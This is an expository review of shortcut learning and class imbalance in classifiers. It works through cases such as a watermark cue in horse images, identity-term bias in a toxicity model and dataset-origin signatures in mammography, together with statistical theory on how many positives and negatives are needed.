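Four fifths of the horse images had no tag, but the classifier still used the tag because it could recognise the untagged images in other ways. A cluster analysis of its decisions found that it also used the horse and rider together and the wooden hurdles of show-jumping events. The tag only had to be reliable when it was present, and tagged pictures of anything else, which would have made it less reliable, were apparently very rare or absent. Many of the untagged horse pictures came from riding tournaments, so a few photographers who covered such events could account for both the tags and the hurdles.

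This case fits a lack of positivity better than a structural conflict, since a horse is usually recognisable without a watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. Its average precision on the horse class, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives, was 81.6%, against 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Erasing the watermark left the network's prediction practically unchanged, so a classifier could do just as well without it. The scores did not show that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the watermark, and the artefact went unnoticed for almost a decade.

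Each of the 20 object classes had its own detector, which treated most of the other images as negatives, so horses were a minority class by ratio. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly blame the small, undiverse training set, which had too few examples of some classes. They also blame the Fisher vector method, which computes separate features for different parts of the image and so makes it easy to pick out a cue that is always in the same corner. But the deep network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding its developers had added to make the images square.

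The third case concerns text. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained networks to detect toxic comments, using 127,820 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the held-out data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Assuming the same rate in training, the word frequencies that Dixon and colleagues report imply the figures in the last column:

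| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied toxic share among comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

About 640 comments contained the word "gay", and roughly 270 of those were harmless, so the data did include counterexamples. But toxic comments tend to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found that their networks were sensitive to length, so short harmless comments with the word were probably the scarcest combination. People had labelled the comments by reading them, which suggests that the text usually contained enough information to label them correctly without relying on the word. The problem is therefore mainly a shortage of certain combinations, though for a network too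 simple to use the context, the word would be useful evidence and the conflict would be structural.

Dixon and colleagues tested the explanation by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words and were almost certainly harmless. They chose the passages so that, at each text length, comments with a given word were toxic no more often than comments in general. As a control, they added 4,620 random passages instead. They measured bias by adding up, for 51 identity terms, the difference between the false-alarm rate for sentences with that term and the overall rate, ignoring the sign. The chosen passages reduced this total by 29%, while the random ones slightly increased it. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one, was 0.960 before and 0.959 after.

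Toxic comments were the minority class, with around 12,000 training examples, but the added examples were all non-toxic. They made up less than 4% of the enlarged dataset and worked because of the words in them. They also came from encyclopaedia articles, a new source written in a different style from the comments. A network could in principle have learned only that encyclopaedic prose is harmless, without changing how it treated those words. But the improvement appeared on short artificial sentences in a conversational style, which suggests that the network learned more than this.

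### New positives from new sources in 2026

A recent case is closer to the tumour example, because it has few positives and an obvious way to get more. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, used 5,997 breast-screening exams from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, of which only 149 were suspicious. They took a network pretrained on mammograms, kept it fixed and trained only a final weighted sum. Then they added abnormal cases from two public collections, the Chinese CMMD and CBIS-DDSM, which consists of scanned film. All the negatives still came from Newfoundland and Labrador, as did the test exams:

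| Training data | AUC | Suspicious images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With CMMD positives | 0.644 | 55% |
| With CBIS-DDSM positives | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% |

Every addition made the classifier worse. The test set contained only about 30 suspicious exams. The clustering problem also affects the significance tests, which treated the four images from each exam as independent. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their p-values too low.

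They attribute the decline largely to differences between the datasets. When they trained the final layer to identify which of the three collections an image came from, it was right at least 98.8% of the time for each, although all the images had been processed identically. Each external collection has more than 1,600 abnormal cases, compared with about 100 suspicious exams in the local training data. A rule that recognised external images could therefore have labelled most of the training positives correctly without detecting any lesions, and it would have been useless on the local test set.

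Another of their results does not fit this explanation well. They tested the classifiers on mixed sets in which some positives came from the external collections and all negatives were local. A classifier that had learned to recognise external images should have identified those positives easily, yet the AUC was only about 0.65. Other explanations are possible. The external collections consist mostly of clearly visible cancers, while findings at screening are often subtle. Each training batch of 80 images also contained 20 positives, however many were available, so the local positives must have appeared much less often once the external ones were added.

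The experiment shows that positives from new sources can do harm, but not how much of the harm came from a shortcut. Testing that would require normal exams from the same external sources, and neither collection has any.

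## Few examples or an uneven ratio: what more negatives can settle

The tumour detector has only 100 positives, with 30 negatives for each. Negatives are usually much easier to get, and the developers could probably collect another 30,000 tumour-free slides long before they found another 100 tumours. Those slides would be a poor substitute for more tumours, because extra negatives soon stop adding information about what the positives have in common. They can still eliminate some shortcuts, but they also make the ratio more uneven, which causes other problems.

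### Precision depends on the number of positives

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, worked out how precisely logistic regression can estimate its weights when one class is rare. The model is

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − β·x))

where x is the list of features, β holds their weights, and the intercept α sets how common positives are overall. Wang lets the dataset grow while the positives become an ever smaller share of it, although their number n (n₁ in the paper) also keeps growing. In the model, α falls towards minus infinity and β stays fixed. Wang's example is drivers who make phone calls. The call makes an accident more likely, but an accident is still improbable.

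Write θ for α and β together and θ̂ for the estimate. Wang proves that

√n (θ̂ − θ) → N(0, V)

so the error follows a bell curve whose width is proportional to 1/√n. In ordinary logistic regression, the error shrinks with the square root of the total number of examples, but here the total drops out. Four times as many positives would halve the error, while four times as many negatives would leave it about the same.

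Developers can therefore discard most of the negatives with almost no loss of precision in the model's estimates, as long as the remaining ones still greatly outnumber the positives. The estimates become less precise if developers cut the negatives to roughly the number of positives. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, extended the theorem to models that replace β·x with any smooth function, such as a neural network. They applied it to advertising data with more than 0.3 trillion records, most of them adverts that nobody clicked.

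Both versions of the theorem assume that the data can determine every parameter. This assumption fails for a network with 11 million weights trained on 100 positives, because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The theorem is better read as a best case. Even when the model is correct and has few parameters, extra negatives do not make up for a shortage of positives.

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, had already studied a more extreme case, in which the number of positives is fixed and the number of negatives grows without limit. The intercept diverges, but the weights usually converge to a finite value β, which depends on the positives only through their average. At this β, the average of the negatives, each weighted by e^(β·x), equals the unweighted average of the positives.

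If the negatives follow a bell curve and their features are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each weight in the solution equals the positives' average on that feature. An irrelevant feature should have a weight of 0, but its average over 100 positives will typically differ from 0 by about 0.1. Its weight will be off by the same amount, however many negatives are added.

### The value of each extra negative

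The standard error of a chance difference between class averages, √(1/n + 1/(nk)), shows how quickly extra negatives lose their value. Its square is (1/n) × (k + 1)/k, and with unlimited negatives it would be 1/n. Dividing the second by the first gives the efficiency of k negatives per positive:

k / (k + 1)

| Negatives per positive (k) | Efficiency | Standard error with 100 positives |
|---|---|---|
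| 1 | 50% | 0.141 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.112 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.105 |
| 30 | 97% | 0.102 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.100 |

The tumour data are already at 97%, so by this measure an unlimited supply of tumour-free slides would help about as much as three more tumour slides.

The formula comes from epidemiology, where positives are called cases and negatives are called controls. In *A Simulation Study of Relative Efficiency and Bias*, Bertke, Hein and colleagues (2013) explain that it holds for large studies in which the feature has no true effect on the outcome. An irrelevant feature has no such effect, so the formula suits chance correlations well, but it can badly underestimate the value of negatives for learning about a causal feature.

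Bertke and colleagues simulated groups of 5,000 workers, about 100 of whom died of a disease. They compared an analysis that used five controls per case with one that used the whole group. When exposure to a chemical had no effect, the five-control analysis was 80% to 85% as efficient as the full one, close to the predicted 83%. When the effect was strong and the distribution of exposures was skewed, it was only 10% as efficient, and they estimate that reaching 80% would take about 50 controls per case.

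A likely reason is that the deaths were then concentrated among heavily exposed workers, and a small sample of controls contained few people with similar exposures. The informative negatives are those that resemble the positives. Similarly, *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) finds that, in Owen's setting, the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the distance between the positives' average and the negatives. Wang and colleagues derived the best way to discard negatives, and it favours keeping those to which the model gives a high probability of being positive.

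Choosing negatives well can therefore be better than adding more. *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* reports that in one study of how two risk factors interact, three controls chosen by their exposure were about as useful as eight ordinary matched controls.

Epidemiologists often stop at four controls per case, because a fifth adds only 4% to the efficiency, as *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* notes. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, show that this reasoning assumes a test of one feature at a time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Geneticists test millions of features, so they use a much stricter threshold. If a study with one control per case has a 20% chance of detecting a real association at that threshold, the chance rises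 to 65% with four controls, 78% with ten and 84% with 50.

Katki and colleagues found the same pattern in real data with 578 cases of pancreatic cancer. A genetic variant linked to the disease passed the significance threshold in 24% of random samples with four controls per case, and in all samples with 50 controls per case. A small gain in precision matters more when a real feature has to stand out among millions of chance associations, and a classifier that searches thousands of features faces a similar problem. But they calculate that even an unlimited number of controls helps only about as much as doubling the number of cases in a study with one control per case.

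### Events per variable

A common rule of thumb in medical statistics also counts only the rare class. It recommends at least ten events for each variable in a logistic regression, where the number of events is the size of the smaller outcome group. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* gives the formula as

events per variable = min(events, non-events) / q

where q is the number of parameters that the model estimates. The tumour data have 100 events, enough for ten variables. The final layer of ResNet18 has 512 features, which leaves about 0.2 events for each, and this ignores the millions of weights in earlier layers.

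*Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* describes a study that mistakenly planned for ten patients per variable instead of ten events. It had 115 patients and a model with six variables, but only 18 patients had lost a clinically relevant amount of muscle. The model therefore had three events per variable, and the researchers labelled it exploratory.

The threshold of ten events per variable has weak support. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) compares three well-known simulation studies with different conclusions. One supported the threshold, another found serious problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and a third found that such problems could persist above ten. In the paper's own simulations of 465 scenarios, the errors also depended on the total sample size, so it is a mistake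 to ignore the size of the larger group completely, as the rule does.

They trace much of the disagreement to datasets in which some combination of variables separates the two outcomes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite best weights, because larger weights always fit a little better. The earlier studies detected and handled these datasets differently, and even a few such datasets could dominate the results. Perfect separation is a nuisance to remove when a statistician is estimating the effect of a drug, but it is normal for a neural network trained on 100 positives, so the rule offers little guidance on how many positives such a network needs.

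### Which shortcuts negatives can rule out

Precision is only part of the question, because negatives can also supply counterexamples. If every tumour slide has some irrelevant cue, the expected number of tumour-free slides that contradict the shortcut depends on how common the cue is among negatives:

| Share of negatives with the cue | 100 negatives | 3,000 negatives | 30,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
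| 50% | 50 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Negatives are very effective at ruling out common cues, such as features that occur by chance in about half of examples. Hackstein and Bender point out that surplus negatives also add variety, which helps the classifier learn features relevant to the task.

A rare cue is much harder to eliminate. A cue that appears on one slide in 10,000 might have three counterexamples among 30,000 negatives, but the shortcut still classifies the other 29,997 correctly. A flexible network can memorise the three exceptions and keep the shortcut. If the cue never appears among the negatives, as with the reddish tint, more negatives from the same hospitals provide no evidence against the shortcut.

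Owen's limit shows what happens to a rare cue that gets onto a few positives by luck. For a yes-or-no feature that is independent of the others among the negatives, the limiting weight is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

β = ln[s / (1 − s)] − ln[q / (1 − q)]

Here s and q are the shares of positives and negatives with the feature. Suppose a watermark appears on one image in 1,000 and, by chance, is on one of five positives. Then s is 0.2, q is 0.001, and e^β is about 250. Even with infinitely many negatives, the model multiplies the odds of a positive by about 250 whenever an image has the watermark. More negatives improve the estimate of q, but only more positives could correct the estimate of s. Katki and colleagues make the same point about genetics, where more controls do not help if few cases carry a rare marker.

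Negatives can show only that a rule is too broad, so they cannot refute a shortcut that is only too narrow. Consider the rule "the slide contains cancer cells and has a reddish tint". It correctly rejects every tumour-free slide, tinted or not, because none contains cancer cells. It also accepts all 100 tumour slides in the training data. But it misses tumours at every hospital with a different stain. To expose this error, the developers need a tumour slide without the tint.

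### Varying the number of positives and the ratio

Hackstein and Bender tested how surplus negatives affect an existing shortcut, using tumour images from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from several hospitals. They chose the data so that 90% of the 100 positives had a particular hospital cue, but only 10% of the negatives did. They varied k and measured the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and cue. Accuracy was lowest at k = 1, where the classifier relied partly on the cue. It rose at moderate values of k and fell again at k = 30.

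Raising k from 1 to 30 increased the number of tumour-free images with the cue from ten to 300, but the number of tumour images without the cue stayed at ten. The classifier could learn from the extra negatives that the cue does not guarantee a tumour, but not what tumours look like when the cue is absent.

Hackstein and Bender planted the cue, which behaves like collection bias, so their experiment tests whether a shortcut persists, not whether chance creates one. A feature assigned by coin flip would appear on at least 90 of 100 positives less than once in 10^16 attempts.

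They attribute the decline at k = 30 to the severe imbalance. Their training method may have contributed, because each batch contained equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 30 negatives per positive, training used each positive about 30 times as often as each negative, which makes the positives easier to memorise.

Another of their experiments, without the planted cue, varied n and k separately. It used Camelyon17 and two tasks based on CelebA, recognising smiles and gender. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of positives found with the share of alarms that are correct:

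| Training data | Smiles | Gender | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positives, 1,000 negatives | 77.6 | 80.1 | 87.8 |
| 100 positives, 3,000 negatives | 81.3 | 82.2 | 86.8 |
| 200 positives, 2,000 negatives | 85.0 | 88.4 | 92.7 |

Doubling both positives and negatives raised the score by 5 to 8 points. Tripling only the negatives added more images but changed the score by between −1 and +4 points. The standard-error formula predicts a difference like this, because chance error falls by 29% when both classes double and by 3% when only the negatives triple. The comparison between ratios is less certain than the comparison between numbers of positives, because F1 also depends on how common positives are in the test set.

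Without balanced batches, tripling the negatives lowered the score on all three tasks, by 1.6 to 4 points. The same extra images helped with smiles and gender when the batches were balanced. Some of the damage that people blame on imbalanced data therefore comes from how the training procedure handles the imbalance.

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*. They assume very little about the shape of the true rule and consider the worst case in which the classes become more or less common between training and testing. They prove that no method can then do fundamentally better than one that discards the surplus negatives. In their experiments with neural networks, the number of minority examples also limited test accuracy. Because the proof concerns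 the worst case, surplus negatives can still help in a particular dataset, as the smile and gender scores show.

### What the ratio does by itself

An uneven ratio can cause errors even with plenty of positives. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows this for the max-margin classifier, the linear rule that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Logistic regression approaches this rule when trained long enough on classes that a linear rule can separate.

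With a single feature, the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest negative and the lowest positive, and no other example affects it. Suppose each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with the negatives centred on −4 and the positives on +4. The ideal boundary is at 0. But the more examples a class has, the further its most extreme member tends to be from the centre. The highest of 3,000 negatives is typically about 3.5 above their centre, at −0.5, while the lowest of 100 positives is about 2.5 below theirs, at 1.5. This puts the boundary at about 0.5, too close to the positives.

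The classifier now misses about one new positive in 4,300 instead of one in 32,000, which is about seven times as many. Both rates are tiny because the argument applies only to classes that barely overlap. If the developers kept only 100 negatives, the two classes would extend equally far on average and the boundary would return to about 0.

This shift comes from the ratio and hardly depends on the number of positives. With 100,000 positives and three million negatives, it would still be about 0.35, provided the classes were far enough apart to remain separable. The shift grows slowly with the ratio, because the maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2 ln N). A million negatives and 100 positives would give a shift of about 1.2.

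The effect of extra negatives also depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class is spread evenly over a fixed interval, the most extreme examples of both classes soon lie close to the ends of their intervals. Extra negatives can't fall much further out, so they hardly move the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding negatives does not reliably help in that case and can make the result slightly worse.

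Imbalance between groups has a different effect. In a plot of two equally sized classes, the horizontal axis is a causal feature and the vertical axis is a spurious one. Most positives are at the upper right and most negatives are at the lower left, with minority groups in the other two corners. The two large groups extend further towards the middle than the small ones, so they alone can determine the position of the widest gap between the classes. The boundary is then diagonal, as it would be without the minority groups, and the classifier gives weight to the spurious feature.

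Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that this happens if the large groups reach further than the small ones and the difference is greater than the distance between the group averages on the spurious feature. For groups of 3,000 and 100 examples, the difference in reach is about one standard deviation, so the proof covers weak spurious features at these sizes. A stronger spurious feature could still tilt the boundary somewhat.

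So class imbalance shifts the boundary, and group imbalance changes its direction. A developer can correct the shift by changing the threshold, but this will not correct the direction. In the tumour example, too many negatives alone would make the detector report too few tumours, but would not make it rely on the stain.

The theory applies to linear classifiers with idealised data. Chaudhuri and colleagues also examined features that a network had learned from photographs of birds and found that the groups' distributions did have tails. Balancing the groups in CelebA raised worst-group accuracy from 36% to 83%, which fits the theory but also fits other explanations. They say only that the mechanism might contribute.

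Their result differs from Wang's, in which extra negatives do no harm, because the two make different assumptions about the data. Wang's classes overlap, so all the examples near the overlap help to determine the weights, and the number of features stays fixed. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' setting the classes are separable, and only the most extreme examples affect the weights. A neural network with few positives is closer to the separable case. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, find that having many features distorts the scores a classifier gives its training examples, which explains why overfitting harms the minority class more. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) observes that no general theory yet connects the ratio, the geometry of the data and the classifier's error.

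### Imbalance during training

The ratio also affects the order in which a network learns the classes. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) trained networks on data with 60 negatives per positive. Within the first pass through the data, the networks classified every example as negative, which Francazi and colleagues call the minority initial drop.

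It follows from how training works. At each step, the procedure computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the total error, and this gradient is the sum of one contribution from each class. At the start, the size of each contribution is roughly proportional to the number of examples in the class. Let C be the size of the other class's contribution divided by that of the class in question, and let φ be the angle between the two. For small enough steps, the error on the class falls only if

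1 + C cos φ > 0

If the contributions are equally large, this condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. For the minority class at a ratio of 60 to 1, C is about 60, and the condition fails once the angle between the contributions exceeds 91 degrees. The network then improves on the negatives at the expense of the positives. It starts to learn the positives only after the negatives' contribution has become small. Francazi and colleagues expect this delay to grow in proportion to the ratio.

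They tested the explanation by rescaling the two contributions to the same size at every step, and the drop disappeared. After about 200 passes through the data, the rescaled version had overtaken the best result that ordinary training reached in 3,500 passes.

Rescaling was not enough with small random batches, which most developers use for training. At 60 to 1, a batch of 64 examples contains about one positive on average, and a third of the batches contain none. A contribution based on one or two positives points in a fairly random direction, and rescaling does not make that direction more accurate. Putting equal numbers of each class into every batch prevented the drop.

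A related problem arises when researchers test whether two samples come from the same distribution by training a classifier to tell them apart. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) explains that if one sample is much larger, the classifier can achieve a low error by favouring it and may miss a real difference. Giving the smaller sample more weight may help but does not solve the problem.

The class ratio matters less as training continues. Francazi and colleagues found that the relative size of the gradients governs learning, and that this relative size matches the class ratio early in training but not later. A class that is harder to learn can lag behind for the same reason, even if it has as many examples as the others. Hackstein and Bender cite this work when they write that imbalance biases a network's learned features towards the majority class. But Francazi and colleagues measured how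 soon the networks learned each class and did not test whether the networks used causal or spurious features.

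## Why training picks the shortcut among the rules that fit

The tint rule and the cell rule both fit the training data, so the choice between them depends on the model's inductive bias, which in neural networks often favours the shortcut. One cause is that training tends to learn the features that are easiest to extract. Another is that a large network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, which is easy if there are only a few.

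### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find rules with simple boundaries. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the boundary a classifier needs to use it. The simplest features separate the classes with a single cut-off. If positives and negatives alternate in bands along the feature, the boundary needs more pieces, such as four pieces for five bands. The paper's example is telling white swans from bears. Colour needs one cut-off and fails only on polar bears, while shape is almost perfectly reliable but needs a complicated boundary.

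Researchers tested the strength of the bias toward simple features on artificial data with 50 features. One feature separated the classes at a single cut-off, and the other 49 separated them into five bands. Any one feature was enough to classify every example correctly. After training, the researchers scrambled some of the features by shuffling their values among the examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, but scrambling all 49 others changed neither their answers nor their confidence. The networks could learn the banded features, because they reached 100% accuracy when trained on data without the simple one.

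The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. Zeros always appeared with cars, and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, more than the simple feature allows, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions, which was easier than switching to a feature that had none.

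Training favours features that separate the classes with a single cut-off. In the first steps, the weight on a feature moves roughly in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and this difference is large for such features. If the positives lie in a middle band with negatives on both sides, the two averages are the same and the weight hardly moves. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer soon classifies nearly everything correctly using the simple feature. Little error then remains to push the network towards the banded one.

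Shah and colleagues built their datasets to contain one clearly simple feature, and they hypothesise that spurious features are usually the simple ones. This hypothesis fits the tumour example, where the tint is an average colour and cancer cells are identified by their shape and arrangement. But if a disease changed the colour of the tissue and the shortcut were a faint texture, simplicity bias would help the classifier avoid the shortcut. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

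Simplicity bias may also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can perform worse on a group merely because that group's examples are more complex for it, even if the data are balanced.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Because availability also affects which features a classifier uses, the classifier can rely on a shortcut more than the training statistics justify.

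One study generated balanced datasets with a causal feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most 90% of the time. To make the shortcut more available, it multiplied the shortcut's values by a constant, which has the same effect as repeating the shortcut in many parts of the input. It compared each network with the best possible classifier, because even that classifier gives some weight to a shortcut that carries extra information. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did. If the constant was large enough, they favored the shortcut over the causal feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias, and purely linear ones showed little.

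A feature's size in an image has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues made images of a circle and a square, with each shape's colour carrying one feature. ResNet18 relied more on the larger shape. With the availability ratio set to four, it did so even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. In a tumour slide, a stain likewise tints the whole image, while the cancer cells may occupy a small part of it.

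Their theory gives a simple criterion for a wide network with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's availability and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence once it is 24% more available. The derivation involves several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

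Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet18 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird was always 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy partly recovered when they enlarged the birds, covered parts of the background or removed its colour.

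Availability is hard to measure independently of predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose with the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

### The price of memorising exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, offer a different explanation, which does not require the shortcut to be simpler. They consider a shortcut that has exceptions and ask which rule lets a classifier fit the training data with the least memorising.

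In their model, each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. In the majority groups a equals y, and in the minority groups it is the opposite. The classifier is a weighted sum of three kinds of feature:

- a causal feature, equal to y plus a lot of noise
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus very little noise
- N further features that are pure noise

The pure noise makes memorising possible. If N is very large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. A classifier can therefore add a multiple of one example's noise vector to its weights, which changes that example's score and hardly affects any other.

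On separable classes, long training approaches the max-margin classifier. Among the rules that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, this classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights, ‖w‖². Raising an example's score by c through memorising its noise adds c²/v to ‖w‖², where v is the sum of the example's squared noise values.

Consider a rule based on the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues give that feature a weight of about 1.3, which is enough for every majority example to reach a score of 1. The same weight pushes minority examples down to as low as −1.6, so the classifier has to memorise each of them and raise its score by about 2.6. That costs 6.8/v per example. With n_min minority examples, the total is roughly

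‖w‖² ≤ 1.7 + 6.8 × n_min / v

Now consider a rule based on the causal feature. That feature is noisy, so a fixed share of all n examples falls short of the required score, whichever group they belong to. The classifier has to memorise those, and for some constant C the price is

‖w‖² ≥ C × n / v

The difficulty of fitting the training data grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the causal rule. The shortcut is therefore easier to fit when exceptions are a small enough share of the data.

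Their Theorem 1 extends this from two pure strategies to every possible weighted sum. It applies only when there are at least 100 exceptions and they make up at most one in 2,001 examples, so the dataset must have more than 200,000 examples. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier is then very likely to mislabel at least two thirds of new examples in the worst group, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features, the classifier can't memorise examples, and in one such case, a classifier trained with equal weight on every group has a worst-group error below a quarter, given unlimited data.

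The proof applies only when exceptions are extremely rare, but simulations with 3,000 examples showed the same effect when exceptions made up 10% of the data. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

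They then varied the size of real classifiers. For CelebA, they trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair. For Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of image features. Training gave each group equal total weight:

| | Worst-group error of the best small model | Worst-group error of large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | more than 60% |
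| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

The small models got some of the training examples wrong, and the large ones got none wrong. The average error on new images fell as the models got larger.

Model size mattered only when the training loss was weighted. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds for models of every size. A small network trained in the ordinary way can get the exceptions wrong, since they add little to its average error. Weighting makes those errors add much more to the loss, and a large network can avoid them by memorising the exceptions, while a small one cannot.

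The argument only works if the causal feature is noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true, and that a causal rule could instead be accurate but complex. If cancer cells are plainly visible on every tumour slide, a model that uses the cell rule has nothing to memorise, and the argument doesn't explain why training would pick the tint instead.

### When the causal feature is always right

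*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied this easier case. In its tasks, a linear boundary on the causal features separates the classes perfectly, while the spurious feature sometimes disagrees with the label, so neither noise nor complexity can explain why a classifier uses the shortcut.

A simple example suggests that training should not pick the shortcut. In it, a causal feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and a spurious feature equals B or −B and matches the label's sign in a share p of examples. The data lie at the corners of a rectangle, with the two classes on opposite sides. The max-margin boundary runs midway between those sides, so the classifier ignores the spurious feature even if p is 99%.

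Real data are less tidy, which leads to what Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. They fitted max-margin classifiers to images of handwritten digits and found that the weights had to grow as they added training examples. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples. Let w_all be the smallest causal weights that separate the whole dataset with a margin of 1, and let w_min be the smallest that do so for only the exceptions to the shortcut. Because the exceptions are few, w_min is much smaller than w_all. A max-margin classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most of the data and adding small causal weights for the exceptions.

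Writing R for the ratio ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖, and with B equal to 1, they prove that the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

1 − 2√R ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/R − 1

If R is 1%, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify any example that had a margin of 1. If R is 100%, the upper bound on the weight is zero, so the classifier cannot use the shortcut. Between these values the bounds are less informative, and the lower bound gives no information when R is above 25%. This matches Chaudhuri and colleagues' analysis, in which large groups extend further towards the boundary than small ones.

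Geometric skew can arise even when the visible feature is uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, independently of the animal. A network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test photographs were green. They attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels.

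Statistical skew comes from training that stops after a finite time. With all weights at zero, every example pulls equally hard, in the direction of its features multiplied by its label. For the spurious feature, a share p of the examples contributes B and the rest contribute −B, so the first step is proportional to

pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B

In the four-point dataset, the corresponding figure for the causal feature is 1. If the shortcut holds in 90% of examples and B is 1, the first step gives the spurious feature 80% as much weight as the causal one.

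Later steps remove this influence very slowly. The exceptions have lower scores, so each pulls harder than a majority example. Under an exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss, the two pulls cancel when

w_sp = ½ ln[p / (1 − p)]

which is 1.1 for p = 0.9. The spurious weight stays there, and its share of the rule falls only because the causal weight keeps growing. But the causal weight grows with the logarithm of training time. At a learning rate of 0.001, it takes roughly 100 million steps for the spurious weight to drop to a tenth of the causal one, and about 60,000 times as long to drop to a twentieth. In this toy dataset the leftover weight causes no errors by itself. It becomes a problem if the spurious feature is stronger in use than it was in training, or the causal one fainter.

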